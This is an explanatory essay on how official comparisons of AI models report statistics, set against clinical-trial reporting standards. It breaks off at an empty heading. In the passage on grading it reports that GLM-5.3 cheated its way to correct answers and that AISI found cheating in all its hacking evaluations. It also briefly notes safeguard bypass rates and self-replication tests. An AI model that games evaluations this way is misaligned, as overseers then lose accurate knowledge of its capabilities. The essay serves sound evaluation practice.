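# Statistical reporting when official publications compare AI models

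## Who publishes comparisons of AI models, and what such a comparison consists of

An official comparison of AI models is a publication that reports how two or more models performed on the same tests. Government institutes, independent testing organisations and AI companies all publish them. The evaluator is whoever runs the tests and publishes the results. Most results are percentages, one for each model on each test. The evaluator often adds a single score or a sentence that sums up many tests, for example that one model is about as capable as another. How much a reader can conclude from these results depends on what the evaluator discloses with them. AI testing has no set of reporting rules that every evaluator follows, unlike medicine, which has long had agreed rules on what the report of a clinical trial must contain.

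### The publishers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. Some of its publications cover a single model and others compare several. In early 2026, for example, AISI reported on seven models it had tested on two simulated computer networks to see how far each could carry an attack.

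Its American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since the autumn of 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an executive order of 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Reuters was using the new name by 12 October (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Work the centre published before the change carries the name CAISI.

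CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assesses both American systems and those of adversaries. It has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The story also says that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could let politics influence the findings. The centre assessed another Chinese model in September, and NIST has since listed new guidance from it, though no newer assessment of a model, so the story's claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too strong.

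Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when the UK also became its coordinator (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network mostly works on testing methods. Comparisons tend to come from individual members or pairs of members. For example, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

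Outside government, the best-known independent evaluator is METR, a Californian non-profit that estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Other independent evaluators are companies, such as the security firm Irregular, which tested the hacking abilities of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in the autumn of 2026.

Developers publish more figures than anyone else. They usually release a new model with a system card, which reports the tests they ran and the safety measures they took. They also test one another's products. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported for Anthropic that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded Claude models. The result may well be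 right, but readers have more reason to want the details because Anthropic sells the Claude models.

### Who relies on the figures

The British government uses AISI's findings to inform policy and passes them to national security bodies and foreign institutes. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the findings also help companies decide whether and how to release a model, and developers use them to strengthen safeguards. In the United States, CAISI signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support testing when the government buys models for USAi, a platform that offers AI tools to federal agencies. CAISI's remit also includes the state of international competition, so its comparisons are used in arguments about how far China is behind. Developers cite the institutes too, as Fasano and colleagues do when they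 present CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 alongside their own.

These readers need different information from the reported figures. A procurement officer wants to know how the product on sale behaves. A security agency may care more about what a model could do for someone who has bypassed its safeguards, and a minister may read only the first page.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

A good specimen of the genre is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), 21 pages on a model that the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released on 16 June 2026. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model: anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produced, and run it on their own machines. The cover bears the date 8 July, and CAISI released the document on 17 July. (One figure inside, Z.ai's market value, is from 17 July, so somebody must have edited the text after the date on the cover.)

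CAISI tested what GLM-5.2 can do, how well it withstands attempts to hijack it when it works as an agent, and how often it refuses dangerous requests. The main table of scores compares GLM-5.2 with four other models, which are Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which like GLM-5.2 is a Chinese open-weight model. The charts also include other models, such as the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Where Z.ai had published its own claims, CAISI printed them next to its findings and commented on them.

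### How a score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items. CAISI's table covers nine benchmarks. The smallest has 30 problems from a practice contest in school mathematics, and the largest has 489 bugs in real software for the model to fix.

Before testing starts, the evaluator has to decide how to word the prompt, which tools the model may use and how much text it may produce. Adjusting these settings so that a test shows what the model can do is called elicitation, and it can change a score considerably. For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence; without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower. On long tasks, the cap on the computing power an agent may use also matters; AISI has found that raising it changes the agent's measured capability.

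An attempt is one try by a model at one item, and a run is one complete pass through a benchmark or a long task. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. For this reason, evaluators often have a model attempt each item several times. GLM-5.2's score on the 30 mathematics problems shows that CAISI did this. The published score is 98.6%, but a single run through 30 problems cannot give a score between 96.7% (29 right) and 100%. Seven attempts at each problem, with 207 right answers out of 210, would give 98.6%. CAISI's description of its set-up does not include how many attempts it used.

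The evaluator then grades the answers. The mathematics answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which a program can check. For a set of science questions with short written answers, CAISI had another language model decide which were correct. Software tasks come with test cases, and the score is the percentage that the model's code passes. ExploitBench, a benchmark for hacking, gives partial credit. The model gets a version of the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. This version has a known flaw, and the model earns up to 16 "flags" for progressively more powerful ways of exploiting it.

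A grader that checks only the final answer can miss how the model reached it. Pogorelec (2026) reported Irregular's tests under the headline *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. The problem extends well beyond one model, since AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether a correct answer reached by a forbidden shortcut counts as a success, and two evaluators who decide differently will publish different scores for the same behaviour.

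Last, the evaluator reduces the grades to one number, usually by averaging over items and attempts. In the model card for GLM-5.2's successor, *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai instead describes taking three repeats of each of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, crediting the model with every flag it captured in any of the three, and then averaging over tasks. Suppose a model captures flags one to four in its first repeat, and flags one to three and flag five in each of the others. Z.ai's rule gives it five flags for that task, although it never captured more than four in one repeat. Averaging the three repeats would give it four. Either number can be useful, but a reader who compares one model's score under Z.ai's rule with another model's average over repeats will misjudge the two models.

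### Standard errors and confidence intervals

If CAISI repeated a test with new attempts and new items of the same kind, the score would differ slightly. The standard error is the typical size of this random variation. On CTF Archive Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles in which the model must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% ± 2.9 points. CAISI does not label the ± in the table, but it labels the error bars in its charts of the same benchmarks as standard errors, and the ± figures are consistent with those bars in size.

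A confidence interval is a range computed so that, over many repetitions, it contains the true value a stated percentage of the time, usually 95%. It normally extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, here from roughly 34% to 45%. Bars showing one standard error and bars showing a 95% interval look the same on a chart, though the latter are about twice as long for the same data. CAISI's document uses both kinds and identifies them in a caption under each chart.

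Neither of them accounts for systematic errors. If a model's training data included the answers to a benchmark, the model's score will be too high however many attempts the evaluator makes, and the small standard error will make the score look more reliable than it is.

### Versions and safeguards

Evaluations that name the same model may have tested different versions of it. Developers sometimes give evaluators a pre-release version, which may differ from the one the public uses. AISI's November 2025 results on Claude Opus 4.5 came from what AISI called a "pre‑release snapshot". Open-weight models can also vary, because anybody can host them and each host may run them a little differently. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, in a compressed form that seemed to be the one Z.ai offers to users.

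Safeguards against misuse work at two levels. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour that the developer has trained into the model. System-level safeguards are filters and monitors that check the model's inputs and outputs, and a developer can switch them off for a test. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model gets only the model-level safeguards, unless they build the others themselves. An evaluator has good reason to ask for the filters to be off when measuring what a model is capable of, since a blocked answer counts as a failure, but needs them on to learn what an ordinary customer could get out of the product. CAISI tested both ways, so its document contains results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the filters on and with them off. Readers should not confuse the two, because customers cannot buy the versions without filters.

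### One sentence and what it rests on

CAISI's headline finding is that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities are similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in December 2025. CAISI based this finding on a statistical scale that places 35 models by their results on 15 benchmarks, the nine in the table and six older ones. The table omits GPT-5.2, so readers cannot compare its scores with GLM-5.2's.

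Other evaluators have ranked GLM-5.2 differently. In a passage about coding, Z.ai put its capability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software benchmark that CAISI had built. In hacking, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. AISI found the same on short hacking tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it found GLM-5.2 closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and so put the model 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones. Apart from the dispute over coding, these findings are compatible because they measure different things, though readers can't tell that from the headlines alone.

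"Similar to GPT-5.2" depends on five choices that CAISI had to make:

- the statistic
- the uncertainty attached to it
- the models and runs counted
- the version of each model tested
- the state of the safeguards

The headline includes none of them. CAISI gives details of some in its captions and appendices, but the document leaves out others, such as the full list of the 35 models.

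## What clinical trial reports have to disclose

In a randomised clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or a comparator, which may be another drug, a placebo or usual care. Before treatment starts, the groups therefore differ only by chance. The design is strong, but readers can judge a particular trial only if its authors explain how they carried it out, and in the early 1990s authors often left out too much. Two 1994 initiatives to improve reporting led to the 1996 CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) statement, which its developers revised in 2001, 2010 and 2025. Douglas Altman, a statistician who helped lead the work, wrote that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

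*CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents the current version, a 30-item checklist and a diagram that tracks participants through the trial. The team searched the literature for criticisms of the 2010 version, then ran a three-round online survey in which 317 people rated the proposed changes. Most were statisticians or other methods specialists, but doctors, journal editors and 17 patient representatives also took part. Thirty invited experts then discussed the changes over two days in March 2023.

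The checklist covers only reporting. A badly designed trial can satisfy every item if its report describes the design accurately, and Hopewell and colleagues warn against using the checklist to grade a trial's quality.

### The checklist from registration to results

Authors must name the public registry where they listed the trial and give its ID number and the registration date. Readers can use the date to check whether the researchers registered the trial before they had any results. Authors must also say where to find the protocol (the trial's plan) and the statistical analysis plan.

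Outcomes are the things a trial measures to see whether the treatment worked. For each one, the checklist requires authors to report the variable, how they analysed it, how they combined patients' values and when they measured it. For example, they might report systolic blood pressure, as a change from the start of the trial, averaged over patients, at 12 weeks. If they wrote only that they had measured blood pressure, they could later pick the week with the best result. Researchers may change their outcomes or analyses after the trial has begun, and often have good reasons to, but they must declare and explain important changes.

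Authors then report how many people were assigned to each group, how many received the treatment as intended and how many were included in the main analysis. They also report how many people in each group were lost or excluded, and why. The number analysed can differ between outcomes, so they report it for each one. If a trial assigned 500 people to a drug and the main result covers 430, readers can look up what happened to the other 70.

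Each result needs an estimate of the effect and its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. For outcomes with only two possible values, such as death or survival, the report must give the effect in both absolute and relative terms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die on the old drug and 10 of 1,000 on the new one. The new drug halves the risk of death and lowers it by one percentage point, and a company would probably publicize the halving. The 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 2.1 percentage points, so the new drug may have no effect. The same choice of wording arises near the top of an AI benchmark, where a model that improves from 98% to 99% has halved its errors.

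Authors must also report all harms and unintended events in each group, along with how they defined and looked for them. The method affects the count, because researchers who ask every patient about nausea at every visit will hear of more nausea than researchers who wait for complaints. The entry on method is new in 2025, as is one on how staff actually delivered the treatment, as opposed to how the protocol described it.

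Trial reports must name the funder and describe its part in designing the trial, running it, analysing the data and writing the report. This lets readers tell whether a drug company only paid for the trial or also analysed the data. Authors must also disclose their own financial and other conflicts of interest.

### Estimands and patients who stop treatment

Even a complete report can leave readers unsure what its main number means, because some patients stop taking the drug, add another one or die during the trial. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on common rules, addressed this problem in a 2019 addendum to its statistical guidance. The American drug regulator, the FDA, adopted the text as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), a nonbinding recommendation.

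The addendum is about the estimand, the exact quantity researchers want to estimate. They define it before the trial by specifying the treatments, the patient population, the variable they measure for each patient and the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference in averages. They also decide how to handle intercurrent events, which occur after treatment starts and change what a measurement means or prevent it from existing. The FDA guidance describes five strategies for handling these events, which the table applies to a patient in a pain trial who takes an extra painkiller and to an AI model whose safety filter blocks an answer partway through a test.

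| Strategy | Patient takes an extra painkiller | Filter blocks a model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the pain score anyway | Grade whatever the user ends up with, such as a back-up model's answer |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the score if no extra painkiller had been available | Find the score with the filter off |
| Composite | Count the extra painkiller as a treatment failure | Count the block as a wrong answer |
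| While on treatment | Use the scores up to the extra painkiller | Give credit for the steps completed before the block |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not need the extra painkiller | Compare models only on items that no filter would block |

These strategies measure different things and can give very different results. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and its filter blocks the other 20. If a block counts as an error, the model scores 60%. If the evaluator turns off the filter and the model then gets 14 of the 20 right, it scores 74%. An evaluator who drops the blocked questions will report 75%, which describes neither the product nor the model behind it, since blocked questions are unlikely to be typical. A doctor can only estimate how a patient would have fared without the extra painkiller, but an AI evaluator with the right access can run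 the test with and without the filter.

Medical researchers, too, have long been tempted to drop inconvenient cases. Under the intention-to-treat principle, they analyse all patients in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they took the treatment. A per-protocol analysis can make a useless drug look good, because it includes only the patients who followed the plan, on the grounds that a drug can hardly help someone who doesn't take it. Imagine 100 patients on a useless drug and 100 on a placebo. In each group, 20 are frail and will not recover, and 40 of the other 80 will. Side effects make the 20 frail patients on the drug stop taking it. By intention to treat, 40% recover in both groups. The per-protocol analysis removes the frail patients from the drug group only, so it finds that 40 of 80 recovered on the drug, or 50%, against 40% on the placebo.

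The FDA guidance accepts that the effect of being assigned a treatment is not always what doctors and regulators most need to know. It recommends defining the question better and choosing an analysis to match, and it criticises the "naïve" per-protocol analysis.

It also warns about trials meant to show that two treatments are equally good. When patients in both groups stop their assigned treatments or switch to other medicines, the groups' results converge, and the treatments can look more alike than they are. CONSORT therefore has authors state whether they set out to show that one treatment is better, that the two are equivalent or that one is no worse. For the last two, researchers normally fix in advance the largest difference they would still accept, called the margin. CAISI's headline that GLM-5.2 is similar to GPT-5.2 makes this kind of claim without giving a margin. Careless testing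 makes such a claim easier to support, because a small or noisy test will also fail to tell two models apart.

### Network meta-analysis

Most trials compare two treatments, while official AI comparisons often cover a dozen models or more. The closest match in medicine is network meta-analysis, which combines many trials to compare several treatments, including some that no trial has tested against each other. If drug A beat a placebo by 10 points in one trial and drug B beat a placebo by 6 in another, the indirect estimate is that A is 4 points better than B. If each trial's result has a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the indirect comparison is about 2.8, so its 95% interval runs from roughly −1.5 to 9.5. Both drugs clearly beat the placebo, but these results don't establish which is better. The calculation also assumes that the trials had similar patients and methods.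 If the trial of A enrolled milder cases, the 4-point difference may come from the patients rather than the drugs.

PRISMA is a reporting guideline for reviews of many studies, as CONSORT is for single trials. Its extension for network meta-analysis appeared in 2015, after researchers had found serious gaps in the reporting of published work. In *Do reporting guidelines have an impact?*, Veroniki, Tsokani and colleagues (2021) describe similar problems they had found in earlier surveys of 456 network meta-analyses published up to 2015. Half did not report the assumptions the method depends on, and only a quarter were of high methodological quality.

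*Network meta-analysis, a new statistical technique at urologists' disposal* reproduces all 32 entries of the extension. Authors explain why they used a network and how they chose the studies, and they give summary estimates with intervals. They may also discuss a ranking of the treatments. They describe which treatments the trials compared directly, usually in a diagram, and examine whether direct and indirect evidence agree.

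An evaluator who places AI models on a common scale faces the same issues when some models have not taken some of the benchmarks. Two models can then be compared only through benchmarks they share or through other models that link them. Readers need to see which results were measured and which the statistical model estimated. A ranking alone doesn't show this, or how far apart neighbouring models are.

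Authors follow some of these rules better than others. All 19 network meta-analyses examined in *Evaluation of the Reporting Standard Guidelines of Network Meta-Analyses in Physical Therapy* (2022) gave the numbers of studies screened and included, but only 13 properly reported their protocol and registration.

### Evidence that the rules work

Hundreds of journals endorse CONSORT. Endorsement can mean anything from a sentence encouraging authors to use it to a requirement that they submit the completed checklist. The main evidence on whether endorsement makes trial reports more complete comes from a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) gathered 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Some of the evaluations compared endorsing journals with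 other journals, and the review combined their results on 27 measures of completeness, nearly all of them single checklist entries or parts of entries.

Endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27 measures, though the difference was statistically significant on only five. One of the largest differences was in allocation concealment, the steps that stop a doctor from finding out which treatment the next patient will get. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe it adequately, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.25 to 2.61. They were also about 1.6 times as likely to explain how the researchers chose the number of patients. Descriptions of the treatments were equally complete in both kinds of journal.

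This is decent evidence that reporting is better in journals that endorse CONSORT, but weaker evidence that endorsement is the cause. None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, and journals that adopt CONSORT may well have already had more careful editors. The authors disclose that three of the five made up CONSORT's executive and a fourth worked for it, but even they judged reporting in endorsing journals inadequate.

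*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) examined how well five leading medical journals that endorsed CONSORT followed it in practice. For all 67 trials that the journals published in six weeks of late 2015, the team compared the outcomes in the article with those in the protocol or, where there was no public protocol, the registry. They counted an outcome as correctly reported if the article disclosed any change to it, so the results concern undisclosed changes.

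In the 67 trials that Goldacre and colleagues checked, authors had correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes, the ones they had named in advance as most important, and 55% of the secondary outcomes. They had also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial. Discrepancies in 58 of the trials called for a correction, and the team wrote to the journals about each of these trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all the letters they received. Some editors misunderstood the rule they had endorsed. Goldacre and colleagues learned of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they recorded.

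Undeclared changes matter because the more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. The trials in the project had about 14 prespecified outcomes each. If a treatment had no effect on any of 14 independent outcomes, and each had a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, there would be a 51% chance that at least one did. The project had no comparison group of journals that ignore CONSORT, so we can't tell from it how much worse reporting would be without the checklist. It does show that editors at the best-known journals in medicine had endorsed a rule and were not applying it.

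Newer audits find a similar mixture, with large differences between fields:

- *Vasculitis.* Trials of treatments for one group of blood vessel diseases met a median of 83% of the 2010 checklist, according to *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* (2025), and 94% of them were registered.
- *Herbal medicine.* In *The reporting quality of randomized controlled trials in Chinese herbal medicine* (2024), the average for diabetes trials was 54%, and individual trials ranged from 19% to 92%.
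- *Newborn babies.* About 77% of the articles in *Eligible Infants Included in Neonatal Clinical Trials and Reasons for Noninclusion* (2024) had a flow diagram, but only 55% gave the full numbers from screening to results, with reasons for leaving out eligible babies.

It is too early to know whether the 2025 version of the checklist will do better. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials* (Cho and Kim, 2025) applied it to 22 trials from a Korean nursing journal, but the journal had published all of them before the checklist existed.

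I expect a checklist to modestly improve AI reports, especially when someone compares the finished report with the plan. The COMPare team spent between one and seven hours per trial on that comparison.

### How far AI tests resemble trials

A comparison of models is most like a crossover trial, in which each patient takes both drugs in turn. A benchmark item corresponds to the patient, and every model can attempt it. In one statistical study, for instance, NIST gave 22 models the same three benchmarks. When all the models are given identical items, none can get an easier set by luck, so the comparison does not need the randomisation that medicine uses to guard against this.

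An evaluator may still test the models on unequal terms, for example by giving one a better prompt, more tools or more computing power. Since nobody assigns features to models at random, a benchmark can also show that one model scores higher than another without showing why. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 come from different companies, which trained them in different ways on different data, so readers can't tell from a gap in their scores whether any one of these differences caused it.

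Evaluators can repeat most benchmarks cheaply, which makes results easier to check but also makes it easier to report only the best run. A hospital can't quietly repeat a 500-patient trial until it likes the result, but an evaluator may be able to repeat a benchmark over a weekend. If a model's expected score is 60% and one run has a standard error of 3 points, the best of ten runs will average 64.6%. The case for registering a plan and accounting for every run is therefore stronger in AI than in medicine.

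Repeating a test also requires access to the same model. A manufacturer can make the same drug for decades, but an AI company may alter or withdraw a model at any time, and outsiders then cannot check the published score. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone who has kept a copy of the weights can retest the model.

Benchmark items can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score, a problem with no real counterpart in medicine. CONSORT has authors state how others can get the data, but an evaluator who publishes a benchmark's questions and answers may ruin it for testing the next generation of models. Even a private item becomes visible to a developer when an evaluator sends it to a model on the developer's servers. Evaluators can instead publish each model's score on each item and the analysis code, but withhold the questions.

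| Rule for trial reports | For comparisons of models | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Register the plan and its date | Keep | Evaluators can discard unwelcome runs unseen |
| Define outcomes first and declare changes | Keep | Many benchmarks offer many chances of a lucky result |
| Account for every participant | Keep, but count models, items and attempts | Selective omissions bias a score just as they bias a trial |
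| Give each effect with its precision | Keep | Small gaps between models may be noise |
| Disclose funding and conflicts | Keep, and add who provided access to the model | Developers test their own and their rivals' products |
| Describe the treatment in enough detail to repeat it | Change to the exact version, settings and dates of testing | The version may disappear |
| Say how others can get the data | Change to scores and code where the items are private | Published items can enter training data |
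| Report harms in each group | Change to cheating and other unintended behaviour by each model | A benchmark has no patients to injure |
| Say who was unaware of the assignments | Change to whether graders knew which model they were grading | Judgement enters when a person or another model grades answers |
| Describe random assignment and its concealment | Drop where all models take the same items | Nobody assigns items to models |
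| Tabulate participants' age, health and so on | Drop for benchmarks | There are no participants |

### Randomised studies of people using AI

All of the reporting rules for clinical trials, including those on random assignment, apply to studies of people working with AI. In a human uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to attempt a task with or without an AI model and compare the results. Governments and developers use these studies to judge, for example, whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon.

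Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of this work in the summer of 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, 15 of them randomised. The studies had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the findings may not apply to the companies' internal studies.

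One interviewee complained about how little developers disclose when they summarise an uplift study: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" A trial report that left out the length of treatment would fail the CONSORT checklist. Reports also need to describe the comparator, because some control groups can search the internet while others can consult human experts, and a measured benefit over one is weak evidence of a benefit over the other.

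The treatment can change during the study. An interviewee who worked on cybersecurity described a model that began to refuse more requests after an update, when the earlier version was no longer available. If every participant gets the update at the same time, the comparison between the groups remains fair, but the researchers have measured the effect of a changing product. If some participants get it before others, people in the same group have received different treatments. The researchers can ask the developer to keep one version available until the study ends. If that isn't possible, they should report which versions people used and when, as CONSORT's new entry on delivery would require.

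Researchers cannot hide from participants whether they have an AI model to talk to, so some of the measured effect may come from participants' expectations of AI. The people who grade the work don't need to know who had the model, and researchers should report whether the graders knew.

Control participants may also cheat by opening a chatbot on their phones, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get hold of the drug. Suppose AI raises the share of people who complete a task from 40% to 60%, a true benefit of 20 points. In a control group of 100, the weakest 20 secretly use AI, and six of them succeed instead of two. The control group's success rate rises to 44%, and an intention-to-treat analysis finds a benefit of 16 points. If the researchers exclude these 20 people, 38 of the remaining 80 have succeeded, or 47.5%, and the estimated benefit falls to 12.5 points.

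Both figures are too low, and in a study of dangerous uses that makes the model look safer than it is. Paskov and colleagues report a proposal for an amnesty at the end of a study, so that participants can admit to cheating without penalty and researchers can exclude their data. The amnesty is a good idea because it reveals how much cheating there was. Excluding the data makes the analysis per-protocol, which risks bias, so researchers who do this should also publish the intention-to-treat result. Researchers will rarely repeat a study to settle the matter, because they would have to recruit new participants.

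Guidance specific to these studies is starting to appear. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) offers guidelines under five principles, drawing on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. In the American government, CAISSI released the first public draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801) on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence. The centre issued a separate NIST draft on benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, when it was still called CAISI.

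## Choosing the statistic and saying what it averages over

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, states in its summary that AI models can now complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. Apprentice is the second of four levels, which AISI assigns to its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Readers need to know what the average covers, because the 50% would mean something different depending on whether AISI averaged over tasks, repeated attempts at the same task, models or several months of testing.

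The appendix settles part of this. Unless a caption gives another number, each model attempted each task ten times. AISI worked out the share of successful attempts for each task, such as 0.3 for three successes in ten, and then averaged these shares over the tasks. (Whether such an average describes only those tasks or the wider population they represent is a separate question, for which NIST has the terms benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.)

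It is harder to tell which models the figure covers. The summary refers to "AI models", but the chapter on hacking refers to "the best AI models", and the chart behind both shows the best result so far at each date. So 50% is probably the score of the best model AISI had tested by late 2025, though the plural could also mean an average over several leading models. Readers cannot check, because AISI wanted to show trends rather than rank products and did not name the models. Nothing in the document suggests that the figure is an average over months. The definition of the tasks is also inconsistent, since apprentice level means less than a year of experience in the summary but one to three years in the glossary.

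The summary also reports that success rates on tests of self-replication, in which a model tries the steps it would need to copy itself onto other computers, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It doesn't state which models or tasks these rates cover. According to the chapter on the subject, the highest-scoring model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models had passed 60% by the summer of 2025. The scores cover 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks. The summary could have included these details in one more sentence.

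### Averages across models

Suppose an institute tests three models, which solve 90%, 30% and 30% of a set of tasks. The mean is 50%, the median is 30% and the best is 90%. The institute could truthfully write that the models solve half the tasks on average, although none of them solves close to half. The same sentence would be true of three models that each solve 50%.

The mean also depends on which models the institute tested. If it adds two more that score 30%, the mean drops to 42%, although no model has got worse. The median and the best score don't change.

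Few readers need the mean. A government that wants to know what a well-equipped attacker could do needs the best score, since the attacker will use the best model he can get. A company needs the score of the model it is about to buy. The lowest score shows whether an ability has become universal, and AISI relies on it when it reports that every frontier model it tests now beats human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Elsewhere in the same document AISI uses the highest score: models exceed the experts' score on open-ended science questions by "up to 60%". (The 60% is relative. The experts scored 38% on the biology questions, so a model 60% better scores about 61%.)

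The highest of several models' scores tends to be too high, just as the best of several runs does. If five models would each succeed 45% of the time in the long run, and each score has an independent random error of about 5 points, the highest score will average about 51%. A lucky score stays on a chart of the best result so far until another model beats it. An evaluator can remove much of this error by testing the leading model again and publishing the second result.

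### Statistics within an item

When a model attempts an item several times, the evaluator also has to reduce those attempts to one score. The table shows the resulting scores for five independent attempts by a model that succeeds on 20% of attempts and by one that succeeds on 80%.

| Statistic | Question it answers | 20% per attempt | 80% per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over attempts | How often does a single attempt work? | 20% | 80% |
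| At least one success in five | Can the model do it for someone who can keep trying? | 67% | 99.97% |
| At least three successes in five | Do most attempts work? | 6% | 94% |
| Five successes in five | Can someone rely on it every time? | 0.03% | 33% |

Evaluators call the second of these statistics pass@5, or pass@k for k attempts. It suits tasks where the user can try again and can easily tell whether an attempt has worked. A hacker, for example, knows at once whether he has got into a system. But a patient who asks five times about the dose of a medicine may get five different answers and have no way to tell which is right. When nobody will check the work, the rate of success on all five attempts is the better guide.

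A majority score suits people who ask several times and take the most common answer. They may do better than the table suggests, because a correct answer that comes up twice in five tries will win if the three wrong answers all differ.

The choice of statistic can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A always solves 30% of the items and never solves the rest, while model B has a 20% chance of solving any item on each attempt. A has the higher mean, 30% to 20%. But with five attempts at each item, B solves about 67% of the items at least once, while A still solves 30%. A reader can't work this out from the two means alone, because they don't show how each model's successes are spread over the items.

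With enough attempts, a small chance of success per attempt becomes a near certainty of at least one success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses the success rates that evaluators report when they test safeguards, and gives the example of a 1% chance per attempt. The chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is then 98%. If one evaluator reports the average success rate per attempt and another reports the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, their figures for the same model could be 1% and 98%.

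Where a task gives partial credit, the evaluator can also report the best or the worst attempt. Suppose a model makes five attempts at a 20-step network attack and completes 2, 3, 3, 4 and 13 steps. The mean of 5 steps would reassure the network's owner, but the best attempt shows that an intruder might complete 13.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide for organisations that test other people's models. It recommends the mean for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It also recommends that evaluators document how they combined the attempts at each item, because the method "affects what is being measured". Which result counts as the worst case depends on the test, because the public is most at risk from a model's best attempt at hacking but from its worst answer to a medical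 question.

An evaluator can spare readers much of this trouble by publishing the number of attempts and successes for each item. If a model succeeded on three attempts out of ten, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 231 of them include at least one success, so the estimate for pass@5 is 92%. The general formula, for c successes in n attempts, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. It works only when k is no larger than n: ten attempts at an item cannot directly show what a hundred would achieve.

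The counts also matter when some items get more attempts than others. Suppose a model succeeds on 27 of 30 attempts at an easy task and on one of ten at a hard task. Pooling the attempts gives 28 out of 40, or 70%. Averaging the two tasks' success rates gives 50%. The two methods agree when every task gets the same number of attempts, as with AISI's usual ten. But AISI has since released optstop, a tool that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable. This makes good use of a limited budget, but anyone who lets the number of attempts vary should report how they weighted the items.

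### Different statistics in one table

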